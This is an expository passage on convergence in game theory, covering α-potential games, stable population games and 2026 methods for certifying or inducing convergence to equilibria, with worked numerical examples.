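A function that tracks payoffs only approximately can still help prove convergence. *P* is an α-potential if, whenever one agent switches, the change in that agent's payoff differs from the change in *P* by at most α. In a state where *P* is highest, no switch raises *P*, so no agent can gain more than α by switching. If agents in a finite game switch only for gains above α, every switch raises *P*, so they eventually stop at a state where no agent can gain more than α.

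The two bakers provide a numerical case. Suppose the second baker's loaves lower the first baker's price by 1.1 each, while the first baker's loaves lower the second's price by 1. Each can bake at most 6 loaves. We can use

*P* = 12(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁² − *x*₂² − 1.05*x*₁*x*₂.

When the first baker changes output by *d*, the error is 0.05 × *x*₂ × *d*, and the formula for the second baker has the same form. The error is therefore at most 0.05 × 6 × 6 = 1.8, so α = 1.8. *P* is highest when both bake about 3.93 loaves. The first baker's best response there is 3.84 and the second's is 4.03, and each would gain only about 0.01 by switching. The guarantee of 1.8 is far too pessimistic here because it allows for the largest possible change in output. (This game also has a weighted potential, which would locate the equilibrium exactly.)

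The guarantee is weaker if agents take every improvement, however small. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo measure the distance between two games by the largest difference in what any agent gains from the same switch. This distance is α between the agents' game and a game with *P* as its exact potential. In a loop of *m* better replies, *P* returns to its starting value and each gain exceeds the change in *P* by at most α, so the gains add up to at most *m*α. Agents who improve one at a time, in random order, therefore eventually stay among states where nobody can gain more than α times the number of states in the game.

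A two-by-two game can come close to this limit. Suppose the gains around its loop of four better replies are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. The smallest possible α is 1, a quarter of their sum, so the limit is 4. The agents circle forever, and once in each round one of them gains 3.7.

Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, apply the idea to agents who continuously steer a randomly moving state, as birds in a flock adjust their positions. In one version, each agent pays for the effort of steering and for its squared distance from the others. The weight that agent *i* puts on its distance from *j* is ω*ᵢⱼ*. The largest imbalance between any agent and the rest is

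*C* = maxᵢ Σⱼ |ω*ᵢⱼ* − ω*ⱼᵢ*|.

The game has an α-potential with α = (*V* + 3*M*)*C*, where *V* and *M* are upper limits on the variance and the squared mean of any agent's state, each added up over time. For example, if Ann gives Bob, Bob gives Cara and Cara gives Ann a weight of 1, and the weights in the opposite directions are 0.9, then each person has two imbalances of 0.1, which add up to *C* = 0.2. With *V* = 2 and *M* = 1, α = (2 + 3) × 0.2 = 1.

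In Plank and Zhang's model, each agent responds only to its own state and improves its policy by following the gradient of its own cost. If all weights are reciprocal, the policies converge to an equilibrium, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Otherwise they approach an approximate equilibrium at a similar rate, with a remaining error proportional to *C*. The agents must then keep their policies within limits, because α depends on how far their states can stray. At an equilibrium, no agent could do better with another policy based only on its own state, though an agent who could also observe the others might.

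### Stable population games

In some large populations, a different measure falls steadily even though no potential exists. A population game is stable, or contractive, if

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)(*F*ᵢ(*y*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)) ≤ 0 for every two states *x* and *y*.

In a stable game, when people change their choices, the choices that gain users become less attractive, on average, relative to those that lose users. Road congestion has this effect. The joint-project game is not stable, because each new participant makes the project more attractive.

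In rock-paper-scissors with 2 points for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the sum above is −½ times the squared distance between *x* and *y*, so the game is stable. But its incentives form a cycle, and it has no potential.

If half of the population plays rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, the average payoffs are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The population average is 0.31, so the best choice, paper, pays 0.49 more than the average. Call this difference *G*. It is zero only at equilibrium. Under the continuous best-response dynamic, d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *x*, where *b* puts everyone on the best choice, and

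d*G*/d*t* = −*G* − ½‖*b* − *x*‖².

*G* therefore falls at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. It is below 0.19 after one unit of time and below 0.004 after five, and the population approaches an equal split.

The replicator dynamic needs a different Lyapunov function. The product of the three shares, which stays constant in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, rises in this version until the shares are equal. A disadvantage of stable games is that a function that works for one dynamic may not work for another, whereas in a potential game the same function rises under every dynamic with positive correlation.

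### Two methods from 2026

Lakheshar and Rezagholi's potentialization algorithm changes the payoffs, so it does not show that agents settle under the original ones. Only someone who controls the rewards, such as the designer of a group of learning programs, can use it. Every strict equilibrium of the original game survives, and no equilibrium of the new game uses a choice that was always worse than another in the original game.

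In 1,000 random games with three agents and four choices each, 90.6 per cent of the replacement games converged within the time limit, compared with 11.8 per cent of the originals. The replacements' average payoff was only slightly lower, at 0.68 compared with 0.69, but random games may not be representative. Lakheshar and Rezagholi also claim that the loss in payoff can be arbitrarily large, but the family of games they give doesn't show this, because the loss by their formula, (*h* − 1)/(2 + 2*h*), never reaches ½.

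The main limitation is size, because the algorithm has to examine every state.

In *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, Hirota (2026) keeps the original payoffs and asks whether two agents who start from a given state will reach a particular strict equilibrium. For each agent, Hirota takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the equilibrium choice and that of the most probable alternative. The payoffs give a lower bound on how fast each agent's logarithm grows, and this bound depends on the other agent's logarithm. Hirota combines the bounds into a number *E*. If *E* is positive, it never falls, and the agents converge to the chosen equilibrium.

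One agent's progress can make up for the other's lack of it. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 3 for meeting at café A and 2 for meeting at café B. They converge on A if both start with a probability above 0.4 of going there. If Ann's probability *p* is below 0.4 and Bob's *q* is above it, *E* is positive exactly when

*q*²(1 − *q*)³ < *p*²(1 − *p*)³.

Bob must start above about 0.51 if Ann starts at 0.3, and above about 0.77 if she starts at 0.1. In two-choice coordination games like this one, the test identifies every starting point that leads to the chosen equilibrium.

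The test also works in some games without a potential. Hirota gives rock-paper-scissors a fourth choice, which pays each agent 2 if both make it and nothing if only one does. In one example, the first agent starts with a 10 per cent probability of making this choice and the second with 96 per cent. The second agent moves away from it at first, because the other three choices all pay more. But the first agent moves towards it quickly enough to bring the second back, and *E* is positive from the start.

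When agents have more choices, the test misses most of the starting points that converge. Hirota applied it to 100 random two-agent games of each size, each with at least one strict pure equilibrium. The last column shows how many starting points pass at least one of 16 versions of the test.

| Choices per agent | Starts that reached the chosen equilibrium in simulations | Starts that pass the basic test | Starts that pass at least one version |
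|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Every path that converges to the equilibrium passes the test at some point, so repeating the test during learning can confirm convergence early. With four to six choices, the median path passed one of the test's 16 versions in about 40 per cent of the time it needed to pass a simpler test, which requires both agents' lower bounds to be positive. For more than two agents, Hirota replaces *E* with a simulation of the lower bounds. If the simulation hasn't confirmed convergence after a long run, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.
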